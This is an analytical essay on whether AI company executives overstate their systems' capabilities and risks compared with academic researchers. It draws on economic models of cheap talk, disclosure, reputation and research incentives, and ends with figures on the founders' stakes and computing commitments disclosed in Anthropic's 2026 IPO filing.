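# Do AI executives overstate what their systems can do? Their incentives compared with those of academic researchers

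## What counts as overstating, and who is speaking

The heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies say publicly that AI systems already do skilled work, that much more capable systems are coming soon and, in some cases, that those systems could endanger humanity. Investors, customers, job applicants and lawmakers have to decide how much of this to believe, and few of them can test the systems for themselves.

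In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, called the transition to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) starts from that line to examine how the excitement about ChatGPT arose. Altman was both promising superintelligence and warning about it while running a company that was trying to build it.

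University researchers have had their own incentives since the field began, even though people often ask them for a second opinion on the assumption that a professor has no product to sell. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, as LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) recount in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*.

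Many listeners suspect executives of exaggerating to sell, since a company can raise more money if investors think it is close to a historic breakthrough. On this view, even a frightening prediction may advertise the product's power, though people disagree about whether warnings work as marketing.

Academics may also misjudge AI, in either direction, for reasons of their own. A professor may win grants and attention by overestimating its promise or its dangers, and one who has doubted the technology for twenty years has a reputation to lose if it works.

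A claim is overstated when it is stronger than the speaker's evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes it. Claims are judged by the evidence at the time, so a wild guess presented as a forecast is an overstatement even if it comes true, and a careful forecast from good data doesn't become one by turning out wrong. Overstatement is hard to spot from outside because the public may not have seen the speaker's evidence. Staff at an AI company may have watched an unreleased system do things that nobody else has seen, so a claim that looks inflated to the public can be well supported. A claim can also look better supported than it is when a company publishes only its best results.

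### Four things a speaker can inflate

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by some date. A risk claim is a statement that a system is or will become dangerous. Risk claims usually imply capability claims, because most of the harms that people fear from AI require a system that works. (There are exceptions. A hiring tool that misreads applicants' faces does harm because it fails.)

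A speaker can overstate or understate a system's present capability, future capability, danger and safety. Danger is the harm that a system could do, and safety is how well the developer's precautions prevent that harm, so a developer can exaggerate both at once.

Suppose a company sells an AI system, Tessera, that searches computer code for security flaws. The company announces, "Our agent Tessera already finds flaws that no human expert can find, and our safeguards keep it out of attackers' hands." The company has run two tests. In the first, engineers hid 100 flaws in a body of code. Tessera found 40 and a team of human experts found 55, but the experts missed 6 of the flaws that Tessera found. In the second, another team tried 60 times to make Tessera help with an attack and succeeded 3 times.

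The claim about human experts overstates what Tessera can do now. The experts overlooked six flaws, which does not show that they were unable to find them, and they did better overall. The claim about safeguards overstates safety and so plays down danger. The safeguards failed one time in twenty, but a customer will conclude that attackers can do nothing with the product. An official who worries about cyberattacks may conclude from the same sentence that Tessera is dangerous. A tool that beats every expert at finding flaws would be a formidable weapon, though the tests do not show that Tessera is one.

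The distortions would differ with other audiences. The head of the company might tell investors that next year's version will protect a whole bank unaided, a claim about future capability that no test supports. In court, after a customer has lost data, the company's lawyers might understate Tessera's present capability by describing it as a mere assistant to human engineers who make every decision.

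The word "agent" in the announcement can also mislead. LaCroix and colleagues give it as an example of "strategic polysemy", which means using a word with two related meanings in a way that benefits the speaker. In ordinary English, an agent has goals, deliberates and acts independently. In much technical writing, an agent is a program that turns inputs into outputs, now often a loop that calls a language model repeatedly until some condition stops it. Customers hear the ordinary meaning, and a company can fall back on the technical one if challenged. For LaCroix and colleagues, this counts as strategic polysemy even without intent to deceive, as long as the misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

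This is a fair complaint about vocabulary, but it doesn't settle what the system can do. A loop around a language model might do a week of a security engineer's work or get stuck in the first hour, and a customer can't tell which from either the grand word or the deflating description of the mechanism.

### Incentive, motive, belief and falsehood

An incentive is a gain or loss that a speaker can expect from making a claim. If the head of the company that makes Tessera owns shares in it, she has an incentive to make the announcement. That is separate from whether the shares affected what she wrote, whether she believes it, and whether it is false. People who argue that her claim is untrue because she gains if others believe it have skipped these questions.

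An executive might make the same claims about AI even if she owned no shares in her company. People who expect a technology to matter are more likely to found companies that build it, so their belief in it can come before their financial interest.

Medicine has a well-developed vocabulary for this problem. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* covers doctors and medical researchers with ties to industry. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. The conflict exists even if the secondary interest influences nobody, so pointing it out is a judgment of the situation, not the person. Secondary interests include promotion and recognition as well as money. The chapter says policies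 focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it corrupts more. This matters when comparing executives with professors, whose interests often lie in their reputations and are harder to see.

A conflict of interest in AI is a personal or institutional stake that could bias a judgment others rely on. The idea fits a professor who advises a government on AI while consulting for a developer. It fits a chief executive less neatly, because everyone knows that making money for shareholders is part of the job. The problem arises when the executive also asks the public to trust his or her judgment of how dangerous the product is.

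The National Academies argue for considering a speaker's interests, and not just the speaker's motives or the claim itself, because outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and the people who depend on a professional's decision often cannot assess it, or can do so only after the damage is done. This is a good argument for managing conflicts of interest in advance, but it doesn't show that a particular person with a conflict is wrong. Where somebody can test the claim, the test is much better evidence than the speaker's stake in it.

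A sincere claim can still be biased, because incentives can change what people believe. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave people a difficult mental task, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. When everyone was asked privately how well they thought they had done, those who stood to earn money were significantly more confident than the control group. In a later summary, *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, the researchers add that higher confidence also made people more persuasive.

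The participants were judging their own performance on one task, which is quite different from judging a technology, and the experiment doesn't measure how large the effect is among executives or professors. It does suggest that a speaker can both believe a claim and make it for money, though people commonly assume that only one can be true.

Lying is narrower than overstating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, in which a liar makes a statement that he or she believes to be false, intending another person to believe it. An executive who makes an inflated claim about a product but sincerely believes it is therefore overstating without lying. An executive who disbelieves a forecast and makes it anyway is lying, even if the forecast later comes true.

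Bareis thinks neither description fits the people who drive excitement about chatbots. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to argue that they do not care whether what they say is true. That may be right about some of them, but his material consists of company websites, public statements and newspaper articles, and someone who believes a claim could publish the same blog post as someone who does not care whether it is true.

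The head of a company has much the same reason to say its product works whether or not it does. A listener who knows that reason can predict the claim without knowing whether it is true.

### AI washing, hype and criti-hype

AI washing means making false claims to investors or customers about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), used the term when it charged two investment advisers over such claims. One of them, Delphia, said it used its clients' pooled data to make its AI better at predicting which companies and trends were about to succeed, but the SEC found that it did not have the capabilities it claimed. Regulators have since brought more such cases. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen by the Federal Trade Commission alone since 2024.

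Some writers use "AI washing" more widely. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, models it on greenwashing, or faking environmental virtue. Her types include inventing AI that does not exist, overstating a system's autonomy, hiding its limitations, and publishing an ethics pledge with no policy or audit behind it. In the terms used above, these practices inflate present capability or safety, or play down danger. None covers a forecast that later systems will transform the economy, or a claim that a system is more dangerous than it is. The most contested statements by AI executives are of these two kinds, so the law and literature on AI washing cover only part of the problem.

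Firms can also have reasons to hide their use of AI. *AI-washing* (2025) examines how consumers judge companies that use AI but deny it, as well as companies that claim AI they do not have.

Hype is a looser word. Bareis defines it as a social dynamic that people create by staging and circulating an exaggerated and implausible promise in an emotional way. One person can overstate alone, but hype depends on journalists, investors and users passing the promise on, and many of them may do so in good faith. Because exaggeration is part of the definition, anyone who calls a claim hype is asserting that it goes beyond the facts, and has the same duty to provide evidence as the person who made the claim.

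Overstatement is hardest to judge in claims about the future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) coins the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilization that are so distant and vague that hardly anyone can check them now. Its main case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could perform any intellectual task that a human can. The criticism is strong against promises with no date and no definition, but weaker when an executive names a task and a year, because people can check the forecast when that year arrives. The criticism also applies to Belsunces Gonçalves's own claim that AGI lacks technical feasibility, which was no easier to verify in 2025 than the promises he was criticizing.

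Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech (Vice, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*), introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and spreads them by warning about them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives an example from emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces. US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma objects that this concern endorses the manufacturers' claim that the software works. Sharma adds that a law addressing the concern, such as a ban on police use at protests, would not help job applicants whom the software misjudges.

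The example is persuasive because Sharma can cite research against the idea that faces show emotions in one uniform way. The label needs independent evidence like this, because a warning about a system that really can do the feared thing isn't hype. Vinsel meant the term for critics, so applying it to executives who warn about their own products extends it. Many critics do this when they dismiss talk of AI catastrophe as advertising. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer consider that dismissal inadequate, even though they are hostile to the industry.

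### The speakers

Some of the best-known claims come from the heads of frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The heads of firms that sell chips or software are in a slightly different position. Nvidia, headed by Jensen Huang, sells the processors that AI models run on, so it can profit from enthusiasm about AI whichever lab is ahead. Employees of all these companies make claims too. They may know a system's daily failures better than their chief executive does, and they depend on the company for their pay.

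The people speaking from outside the companies are university researchers, academics with company ties (through funding, consulting or a second job) and independent critics, including journalists and campaigners. These critics are independent in the sense that no AI company pays them, but they still need readers.

Several writers argue that researchers contribute to hype or gain from it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) looks for the origins of hype in the research community, and warns that hype can leave people thinking AI is universally good or universally bad. LaCroix and colleagues quote Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's list of those who gain from hype, which includes researchers with departments to fund as well as entrepreneurs with products to sell. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 essay in which Vinsel makes a related complaint, that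 academics who are critical of technology tend to study the latest fashionable inventions and neglect technologies that are already hurting people.

The groups overlap a good deal. Bareis's list of seventeen prominent commentators on chatbots includes the academic computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Altman, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It also includes Eric Horvitz, who is both a computer scientist and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. The critique of the word "agent" also comes from both academia and industry, since LaCroix and Mallory work at Durham University and Luccioni works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Academic" and "executive" are therefore rough labels, and a fair comparison has to account for who was paying each speaker, and for what, at the time of the claim.

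## Economic models of when it pays to exaggerate

Listeners discount a claim when they know the speaker gains from it, and speakers expect them to. Economists have studied this interaction for decades, and their models apply to both executives and professors. In these models, the two differ only in what they know, what they gain by exaggerating and what they lose if they are caught.

### Cheap talk

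Cheap talk is a message that the speaker can send without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. Much of what executives say on stage about the future of AI comes close to this. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a listener can learn from such a message when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different.

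Suppose a company knows the share *t* of a software engineer's work that its new AI model can do, where *t* is between 0 and 1. A customer thinks every value of *t* is equally likely and wants to hand over exactly that share of the work. The company wants the customer to hand over slightly more, *t* + 0.05. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share the customer hands over and the share that side wants. Wolitzky (2024) solves this version of the economic model in *Lecture 4*, for students at MIT.

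The company cannot simply report *t*. If the customer believed exact figures, the company would add 0.05 to each. The customer would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would add 0.10, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Vague words can remain informative because moving up from one to the next changes the customer's behavior by more than a company with a small bias wants.

Say the company uses three words: "weak", "useful" and "strong". On hearing one, the customer assumes the middle of the range that the word covers. A company whose model sits exactly on the border between two words must be indifferent between them, or companies near the border would switch. It is indifferent when the action it wants lies halfway between the two midpoints. Writing *b* for the bias and *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ for successive borders, this means

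*t*₁ + *b* = ½ [ (*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2 ]

which rearranges to (*t*₂ − *t*₁) = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*. Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 here. If the lowest range has width *w*, the three widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 must add up to 1, so *w* = 2/15. The borders fall at 2/15 and 7/15, and the customer hands over 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15 of the work. There is no room for a fourth word, because the extra widths alone (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) would exceed 1.

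Hearing one of three vague words instead of nothing cuts the customer's expected squared error by about 81%, and the company is better off too. But "strong" covers more than half the scale, while "weak" covers only the bottom 13%. When a speaker has an incentive to exaggerate, praise is therefore less precise than an admission of weakness, which is a reason to pay attention when an executive says what a product cannot yet do.

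A larger bias allows fewer words. With two words, the widths *w* and *w* + 4*b* add up to 1, so *w* = ½ − 2*b*, which falls to zero when *b* reaches 1/4. From there on, the only equilibrium (a pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behavior alone) is what economists call babbling, where the customer ignores whatever the company says and learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof of the general theorem, but the theorem itself is correct.

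Some speakers, such as a founder seeking the largest investment she can get, want the listener to think as highly of the product as possible, whatever the truth. Sobel (2007) explains in the survey *Signaling Games* that cheap talk from such a speaker conveys nothing about a single quality, since she would always pick the message that benefits her most. She may still be credible when she makes comparisons. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. By saying truthfully which is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an executive could be believable when saying that a model is better at programming than at law, but not when saying how good it is at either. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because a seller with even a slight preference for selling one of the goods might recommend it whether or not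 it was better.

AI announcements depart from these assumptions. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias, but people disagree about whether an executive who warns of catastrophe gains or loses by it. The speaker in the model also knows the truth, but no executive knows what AI will be able to do in ten years.

An AI company also has more than one audience. Suppose it wants investors to rate its model 0.3 too high and a safety regulator to rate it 0.3 too low. In a private meeting with either, the bias exceeds 1/4 and the company can convey nothing. After a public announcement, both audiences reach the same estimate, *a*. If the company cares equally about both, its loss is (*a* − *t* − 0.3)² + (*a* − *t* + 0.3)². That equals 2(*a* − *t*)² + 0.18, which is smallest when *a* = *t*, so the company does best by telling the truth. Joseph Farrell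 and Robert Gibbons analyzed cases of this kind in 1989. The company has this incentive to tell the truth only if both audiences care about the same number. It can avoid the constraint by telling investors that the model is powerful and regulators that the safeguards are strong, as the maker of the imaginary Tessera did in a single sentence.

### Claims that a listener can check

A company can also publish evidence. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom showed that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer, using essentially the same argument as Sanford Grossman.

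Suppose each company has a test score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and customers initially assume that silent companies average 50. Every company above 50 then publishes its score. The remaining silent companies all score below 50, so customers lower their estimate to 25, and companies between 25 and 50 publish as well. This continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Milgrom calls the customers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

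Customers can only read silence this way if they know that the company has a score to hide. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested relaxing this assumption but did not pursue it. A small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose half the companies have never run the test and cannot prove it. A company that has run it publishes if its score is higher than the one customers would assume if it said nothing. Call that cut-off *x*, as a fraction of 100. The silent companies are then the untested half, with an average of 0.5, and the tested companies below *x*, with an average of *x*/2. The customers' estimate must equal the cut-off, so

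*x* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*x* × *x*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*x*)

which gives *x* ≈ 0.41. A company with a score of 5 keeps quiet, and customers treat it as if it had scored 41. If customers knew that 90% of companies had run the test, the cut-off would fall to 24. It is therefore more informative when a company leaves out a test that every competitor runs than when it leaves out an obscure one.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. Milgrom examined a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer, who expects this, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This inference works if the buyer knows how many results there were. If scores were random, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best three out of ten would average about 82, and the best three out of a hundred about 98. Someone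 reading three scores in a product announcement usually doesn't know how many tests the company ran.

Sobel's survey adds that full disclosure depends on the speaker and listener agreeing about which news is good. They may not agree about AI. A high score on a test of hacking skill will please a customer who wants to find security flaws but worry an official, so a company might hide a score because it is too low or too high.

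It is also easier to prove an ability than to prove its absence. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays at least this well, but not that she can play no better, since she could be holding back. Similarly, a company can demonstrate that a model can do something, but finds it much harder to show what the model cannot do. Safety claims are often about what a model will not do ("it will not help an attacker"), so competition to disclose should reveal more about capability than about safety. It reveals nothing about forecasts, which nobody can verify when they are made.

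### Inflation that fools nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed why exaggeration can persist even when everybody sees through it. In his model, managers care about today's share price, and investors use this year's earnings to predict later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings in ways that investors cannot see, for example by neglecting clients, but this reduces next year's earnings by a larger amount. Investors correctly guess how much of this goes on and subtract it, yet managers still do it.

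Suppose investors expect every company to inflate its test score by 2 points. A company with a true score of 60 reports 62, and investors credit it with 60. If it reported 60, they would credit it with 58. Every company would prefer that nobody inflated scores and investors didn't discount them, but then each could gain 2 points by inflating its own. Stein compares this trap to the prisoner's dilemma.

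He also derives how far managers will go. Let *r* be the annual return that investors require, π the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell, and α the amount by which investors raise their forecast of each future year's earnings when this year's rise by a dollar. Managers keep borrowing from next year until the last dollar costs them

(1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*)

With *r* = 10%, π = 10% and α = 0.2, managers will give up as much as $1.47 next year to show one more dollar now. Managers who never planned to sell would give up at most $1.10, which is the dollar plus a year's return at *r*. Stein notes that π can also stand for the need to raise money by issuing new shares. On that reading, an AI company that must keep raising money to pay for computing power is under more pressure than one that funds itself from profits.

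Stein thought start-ups might feel less of this pressure, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. He quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But young AI companies still face the pressure, because investors who ignore earnings look at something else, such as benchmark scores (results on standard tests), demonstrations or user numbers. By Stein's logic, managers will inflate whatever investors look at. A lab that tunes its model to a famous benchmark takes researchers away from work that customers need, which is a loss even if no investor is fooled.

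In Stein's model, investors discount managers' claims by the right amount because all managers have the same known incentives, but real companies vary. If half inflate their scores by 4 points and half don't inflate at all, investors who can't tell them apart will subtract about 2 points from every score. This overrates the exaggerators and underrates the honest companies by about 2 points each. Anyone who applies one discount to every statement by an AI executive makes the same mistake.

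### The size of the stake and the strength of checking

Models of cheap talk assume that lying carries no penalty, while models of disclosure assume that it is impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) examines the cases in between, where a speaker can lie but faces a penalty that rises ever faster as the claim moves away from the truth. The penalty might come from audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. Almost every speaker still exaggerates, and listeners still allow for it, but speakers exaggerate less when lying is penalized more heavily.

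In Kartik's model, all speakers above a certain level make the highest claim available, so listeners cannot tell the very good from the best. When speakers lose little by lying, almost all of them make that claim. Companies that all describe their latest AI model as the most capable in the world are in a similar position.

A simpler calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how the gain and the penalty interact. Suppose a speaker who inflates a claim by *x* gains *gx* and expects a penalty of *kx*²/2, where *g* is the speaker's stake and *k* measures how strongly others check the claim and punish exaggeration. The net gain, *gx* − *kx*²/2, is greatest when *g* − *kx* = 0, so the speaker chooses *x* = *g*/*k* and gains a net *g*²/(2*k*). All the numbers below are invented.

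| Speaker and claim | *g* | *k* | Inflation (*g*/*k*) | Net gain (*g*²/2*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, claim that others check fairly well | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Academic, claim that others rarely check | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| The same academic, with rivals who check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same executive, forecast for the distant future | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 100 |

The executive in the first row has ten times as much at stake as the academic in the second, but exaggerates half as much because the expected penalty for the same exaggeration is twenty times larger. This difference could arise even if both faced the same punishment when caught, if people caught the academic one-twentieth as often. The strength of checking matters as much as the size of the stake, so knowing only that executives have more money at stake isn't enough to tell who exaggerates more.

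The first and last rows describe the same executive, who may deserve a good deal of trust about audited sales but very little when predicting the next decade. That difference could easily be larger than the general difference between executives and academics. The stake can also be negative, as when a company wants a court to think its product is weak, and the speaker then understates by the same formula.

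The result depends on the shape of the penalty. With a penalty of *kx*²/2, a tiny exaggeration carries almost no penalty, so anyone with a stake will exaggerate at least a little. Suppose instead that any exaggeration carries an additional fixed penalty of 3 because the speaker feels guilty. The executive in the first row still gains 7 by exaggerating. The academic in the second row would gain 2 but lose 3, and so tells the truth. If most people have such a threshold, large stakes are more worrying than the ratio *g*/*k* suggests.

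Listeners can also look at what speakers do. A costly signal is an act that is informative because someone who did not believe the claim would not benefit from it. Sobel's survey traces the idea to Michael Spence's model of education, in which employers learn something from a degree because able students find it easier to earn. However expensive the act is, it must be less costly for those whose claim is true.

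A refund guarantee is a credible signal because it costs a company more if its product is worse. Suppose one company's AI agent fails 2% of its customers and another's fails 20%, and both could charge $100 more by promising a $1,000 refund for failure. The promise would cost the better company an average of $20 per customer and the worse one $200, so only the better one would gain. Building an enormous data center is also expensive, but it is weaker evidence of what the chief executive believes if the money comes from lenders. Even a good costly signal shows only that the speaker believes the claim, which may still be wrong.

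The absence of a signal can also be hard to interpret. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers whose companies have just lost value. Managers who know the trouble is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show investors that the company is sound. The strongest companies don't need to do this, because investors already have reason to trust them. By analogy, a leading AI lab might skip a showy demonstration because its customers already know what its models can do.

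### Reputation

The speakers so far have each made one claim, but someone who will need an audience again has more to lose by exaggerating. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's record. The speaker gains by building trust through accurate claims, and sometimes by later using that trust to mislead the listener.

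Suppose being trusted is worth 1 a year to a speaker, and one big lie is worth 5 but ends that trust for good. A speaker with twenty years left in their career will stay honest, while one who plans to leave in three years will lie. If a share sale raises the value of the lie to 30, even the first speaker will be tempted. A record of accuracy on small matters is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the stakes suddenly jump.

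Reputation also depends on listeners finding out whether a speaker's earlier claims were right, so speakers who promise AGI without a date, or who call it impossible, build no record of being right or wrong.

People with a reputation to protect may say what everyone else says. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled managers whose employers are trying to work out which of them are smart. Smart managers see related evidence, so they tend to agree, even when they are wrong. A manager who agrees with the others therefore looks smart, and can share the blame if everyone is wrong. The second manager to speak may ignore their own evidence and copy the first.

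If something similar happens in AI, ten executives who all expect rapid progress, or ten professors who all dismiss it, may hold far fewer than ten independent opinions. The model fits hired managers and junior researchers best, since they depend on other people's view of their ability. A founder who controls the company risks less by disagreeing with others, and journalists may reward an unusual opinion with attention.

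The economist Paul Romer thinks reputation restrains technology companies much less than it restrains scientists. His *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* discusses a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and had access to the problems, reported that its o3 model solved 25% of them. The best earlier score was 2%. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed the score, partly because OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about such results.

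Romer objects that Glazer was reasoning like a scientist, for whom exposure would end a career. In a market that one company will end up dominating, a lie only has to go undetected until that company has an unbeatable lead. Customers may be disgusted when they learn the truth, but they will have no alternative. In the table's terms, the company expects *k* to be close to zero because the penalty will come after it has won.

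Romer's argument about incentives is a good one, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied about o3. It also holds only if the market ends in something like a monopoly. As long as customers can switch between several good models, a company that loses their trust can lose their business. The argument is more worrying if executives merely believe that one company will win the whole market, because they will then act as though they will never be penalized for exaggerating.

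Romer also gives a rather flattering picture of science, in which being caught lying about a result ended a scientist's career, and he concedes that scientific norms are eroding. Scientists can publish false results without lying.

### The race for priority and the survival of weak methods

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists work largely for recognition, which goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), by Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, explained why this makes economic sense. Funders cannot see how hard or how well a researcher is working, so they reward results. Rewarding only the first person to publish makes sense because it encourages researchers to share discoveries quickly, and because a second discovery of the same thing adds little. But it also gives researchers reason to rush, and to hide their work from rivals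 until they publish.

Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of a result. Six more months of checking would make her 95% sure of whatever she then published, but there is a 40% chance that a rival will publish first and leave her with nothing. For simplicity, assume that she will publish something either way, and that a correct first publication is worth 1 to her and an incorrect one −*P*. Publishing now is worth 0.8 − 0.2*P* on average, and waiting is worth 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.05*P*). Waiting is better only if *P* is above about 1.35, which means the penalty for being wrong must be about a third larger than the reward for being right.

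The race has at least one safeguard in academia, because researchers usually have to publish enough detail for rivals to find mistakes. Dasgupta and David contrast this with commercial technology, where people profit by keeping their methods secret. Frontier labs can claim credit for being first to build a system with some ability while keeping secret what others would need to test the claim.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories whose scientists never cheat and never respond to incentives. The laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results, and more effort slows them down. One in ten of the new ideas they test is true. Journals always publish positive results on new ideas and never publish negative ones. Now and then an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies, with small random changes, the methods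 of a laboratory that has earned a lot of credit from its publications.

In the model, careful laboratories gradually disappear. At the start, a laboratory detects 80% of true ideas and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. Because false ideas are common, the model's formulas imply that 36% of published new findings are already wrong. Once effort falls to its minimum, laboratories wrongly confirm 67% of false ideas, and 88% of published new findings are wrong. Careless methods spread because a careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many new findings as a careful one.

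Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies. They set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at 100 times the original reward, and in some runs made half of all studies replications. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it. The careless laboratories that escaped the penalty had the most publications, so new laboratories copied them. This undercuts the hopeful reading of *g*/*k*, in which a large enough penalty keeps everyone close to the truth. When only a few can succeed, a severe penalty that misses some exaggerators can leave them in charge.

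Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. With the error fixed, laboratories briefly do almost nothing but replications, because these are easy to publish. Effort falls even then, since selection favors low-effort replications, and once it is low enough, careless new research has the advantage and takes over again. The main conclusion still held. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, found that more openness and a different way of awarding grants can hold the process back.

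A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but it doesn't show that the argument describes AI research. Smaldino and McElreath were thinking mostly of psychology and medicine, and cite an estimate that researchers have tried to replicate less than 1% of psychological studies. AI researchers often release their code, and others soon find out whether a method works by trying it. That should slow the spread of weak methods, except where a result depends on a model or an amount of computing power that only one company has.

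The same process could operate on companies. If investors give the most money to the founders who promise the most, unusually optimistic people will end up running the largest AI companies, even if none of them adjusts a claim to please an investor. They would believe their own exaggerations and keep making them after the incentive was gone.

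## Money and standing at stake for executives and academics

In October 2026 Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, published its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the SEC before first selling shares to the public. Anyone can now look up the founders' financial stake. Professors file nothing comparable, so their interests are harder to add up.

### What Anthropic's founders own

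Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, and existing holders sold the other 24 million (Anthropic, 2026), so roughly $79.4 billion went to the company and only $2 billion to those holders.

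In Anthropic's IPO, the company's need for money is a more likely motive for overstatement than insiders' desire to sell their shares, since every extra dollar on the share price brought the company another $956 million. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock at the same price. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the total the company could raise at $118 billion.

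Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, according to the S-1 ownership table cited in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, chief executive Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 1% rise in the price would add about $200 million. Between the close of the first day's trading and November 23, the price fell from $97.17 to $87.64, reducing his paper wealth by about $2.3 billion.

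All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the sale price. In the S-1, however, Anthropic calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. If Amodei keeps his promise, he will still have about $4 billion, and a 1% rise in the share price will be worth $40 million to him.

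The pledge also leaves founders with a financial incentive, since one who wants to fund medical research has as much reason to want a high share price as one who wants to buy luxuries. The same applies to the staff, about half of whom take part in a donation program. According to Canelakes, the company adds up to three shares for each one that a long-serving employee pledges.

The founders cannot sell most of their shares right away. They may have to wait as long as a year, although they could be allowed to sell some after about 180 days. This wait should discourage false claims about products already on the market, because customers will probably discover the truth before the founders can profit. It does not discourage false claims about 2035, because the founders can sell long before anyone can check them.

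Voting rights also matter because they determine who can punish a founder. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single "Class F" share, owned jointly by the founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes and no right to profits. Public shareholders have 49.9% of the votes however many shares they buy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Its trustees' special share gives them no ownership stake, and one trustee, Christopher Stubbs, is a Harvard physicist.

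The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described Amodei's holding as one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder taking a company public. He would have had little say without the supervoting shares, which let the founders issue an unwelcome warning about AI without fear that angry shareholders will vote them out. The shares also protect the founders from those shareholders if they exaggerate, which weakens one penalty for overstatement.

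### Computing bills that need future customers

Anthropic has committed to buy far more computing power than it can pay for from current sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites an amended S-1 of November 10 that lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

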